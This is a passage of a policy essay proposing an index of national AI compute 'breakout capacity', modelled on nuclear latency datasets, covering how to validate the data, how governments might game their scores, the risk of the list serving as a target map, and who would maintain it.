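Numerical estimates require a different standard of agreement. Two coders' estimates of a site's power should usually agree within a factor of 1.4, the margin Epoch AI expects of its own estimates. But agreement is weak evidence of accuracy if both coders use the same model to infer power from cooling equipment. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six estimates based on evidence such as cooling equipment, gas turbines and the number of chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Giving each coder a different part of that evidence would test accuracy much better.

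Old versions must also stay available. Epoch AI's *Frontier Data Centers* (2025) suggests a citation that includes the date of access, and its licence lets anyone copy and redistribute the data. But an access date is of little use if nobody kept that day's file. The maintainers should publish a numbered version every quarter, never alter it, and list corrections separately. Researchers would then have a record made at the time instead of having to reconstruct one, as nuclear scholars have.

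The index should also reproduce known catch-up times. A researcher could take a capability that an American company first reached in 2023, calculate from that year's data how long China would need to match it, and compare the answer with what happened. The formula would probably do poorly at first, because Chinese developers could copy published methods and train on the output of American models. They also weren't trying to break out of an agreement, so they may have moved much more slowly than a state in a hurry would.

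Only a few countries have trained models near the frontier, so a test by country would have very few cases. A test by company would have more, but for many training runs Pilz and colleagues could not match the run to a cluster, so nobody could check its predicted run time against the hardware.

A last test is whether the ranking stays much the same under different assumptions. The formula has no weights like those in Herzog's index, but the values of u, s and preparation time affect the ranking in the same way. The maintainers could draw a value for each from its range a thousand times, recalculating every state's position each time. If one state ranks above another in 950 draws, their order is fairly safe, but if it does so in only 600, the index should report a tie. Each draw must use the same C for every state, or the test will make the ranking look less certain than it is.

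The test should report which states change rank between two versions of the index, because a negotiator will care more about those states than about the correlation. A high correlation would not be enough to validate the index. Jo and Gartzke's index matched Meyer's almost perfectly, but both relied on questionable proxies.

### Could anyone test whether AI capacity deters or provokes?

A researcher could use the index to test whether AI breakout capacity is related to military disputes, as Fuhrmann and Tkach did for enrichment plants. They could instead study outcomes more closely connected with AI, such as export controls, sanctions or sabotage.

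Export controls are the easiest to assign a date to because governments publish them. In April 2025, the US Commerce Department began to require a licence for exports of Nvidia's H20 chips. But controls reduce the number of chips a state can buy legally and also encourage smuggling, so more of its chips go uncounted. Epoch AI notes a *Financial Times* report that smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips between April and July that year. A study could then overestimate how much controls reduced a state's capacity.

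Sanctions are also public, but governments usually have several reasons for imposing them. A state with a large data centre may face sanctions over an unrelated war.

Sabotage would be the most direct evidence of provocation. Some strategists argue that governments could stop a rival's dangerous AI project with cyberattacks or strikes on its data centres. But a successful covert attack may look like an equipment failure, and the victim may want to hide it. A missile strike on a data centre during a war is also weak evidence, since the attacker may have targeted it for the same reasons it would target a power station.

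There are also very few cases. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu found only 24 countries with cloud regions equipped to train AI models. If each had a 5 per cent chance of facing a new restriction in a given year, there would be about 12 restrictions in a decade. If half the countries were close to breakout and this doubled their risk, they would typically face eight of those restrictions and the others four. Even if being close to breakout made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur almost 40 per cent of the time.

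Quarterly data would not solve this. Ten years of records for 24 countries would contain 960 rows but still only 12 events, and the United States might be responsible for most of them. Argentina's two plants caused the same problem in the nuclear studies.

For now, case studies would be more informative than regressions. Researchers could record what officials say about a rival's data centres as they say it, and whether those officials treat the rival as restrained or racing. If an agreement ever limits AI, researchers could then test Fuhrmann's theory with evidence coded before anyone knew the outcome.

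### Gaming the score

Once governments use an index, some will try to change their scores. A state that fears export controls would want a low score, while one that hopes to attract investment or deter an enemy would want a high one. North Korea similarly wanted American visitors to see its plutonium.

A government could lower its score by splitting its chips among sites too small for coders to include, or by having its companies rent chips abroad. Reporting totals by owner as well as by site would make it harder to hide chips at small sites, and the user field would reveal some of the foreign rentals. A company could also buy chips that score badly in H100-equivalents but are good at running trained models, as Chinese companies did with the H20. Recording the chip type would make such purchases visible.

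A government could raise its score by announcing data centres that it has not built or filled. The Federation of American Scientists compared announcements with satellite images at sites in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee and found inconsistencies at both. Images help to check construction, but they cannot show whether the racks inside contain chips. A coder should therefore enter a government's own figures as claims, in a separate column, until someone else confirms them.

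### Who might use the list as a target map

A public list of data centres could help someone plan an attack. The added risk is probably small for the largest sites, because their owners advertise them and Epoch AI already publishes satellite images of many. It is greater for small or secret sites, and for details such as where a company stores its model weights or which substation a building depends on. The codebook doesn't need those details and should leave them out.

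If coders publish how they found a site, the owners of future sites can learn what to hide. For this reason, Pilz and colleagues withheld their method for finding Chinese clusters.

One compromise would be to publish national totals and the largest sites immediately, but withhold the names and sources of sensitive sites for a few years. In the meantime, an outside auditor could check the totals against the full file. This is worse than full publication for anyone who distrusts the auditor, as the United States or China might in an agreement between them.

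Publishing the totals also carries some risk. A government that learns its rival is 72 days from breakout may decide to attack before the rival starts. But its own intelligence agencies would probably have an estimate already, perhaps a less careful one. If so, publishing the range and the assumptions behind it might lower the risk of an attack as easily as raise it.

### Who would maintain it

The academic Nuclear Latency dataset ends in 2012, and a list of AI chips would be out of date within months if no one updated it. The IAEA's database is still maintained, but it depends at least partly on what national officials choose to report. An AI index would need to be as independent as the academic dataset and as steadily maintained as the IAEA's.

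Epoch AI comes closest to providing both, since it updates its data often and makes them available for free. But most of the sites it covers are in the United States, and a Chinese negotiator might not accept an American group's figures for China. A treaty body could have better access but would be under pressure from its members, and no such body exists yet.

A reasonable start would be for two research teams in different countries to code the same sites separately and publish their disagreements. Most of the budget would go to people who can read permits in several languages and are willing to recheck the same buildings every three months. Satellite images would cost less. The Federation of American Scientists gives prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so covering five square kilometres at each of 99 sites four times a year would cost between about $30,000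 and several hundred thousand dollars.
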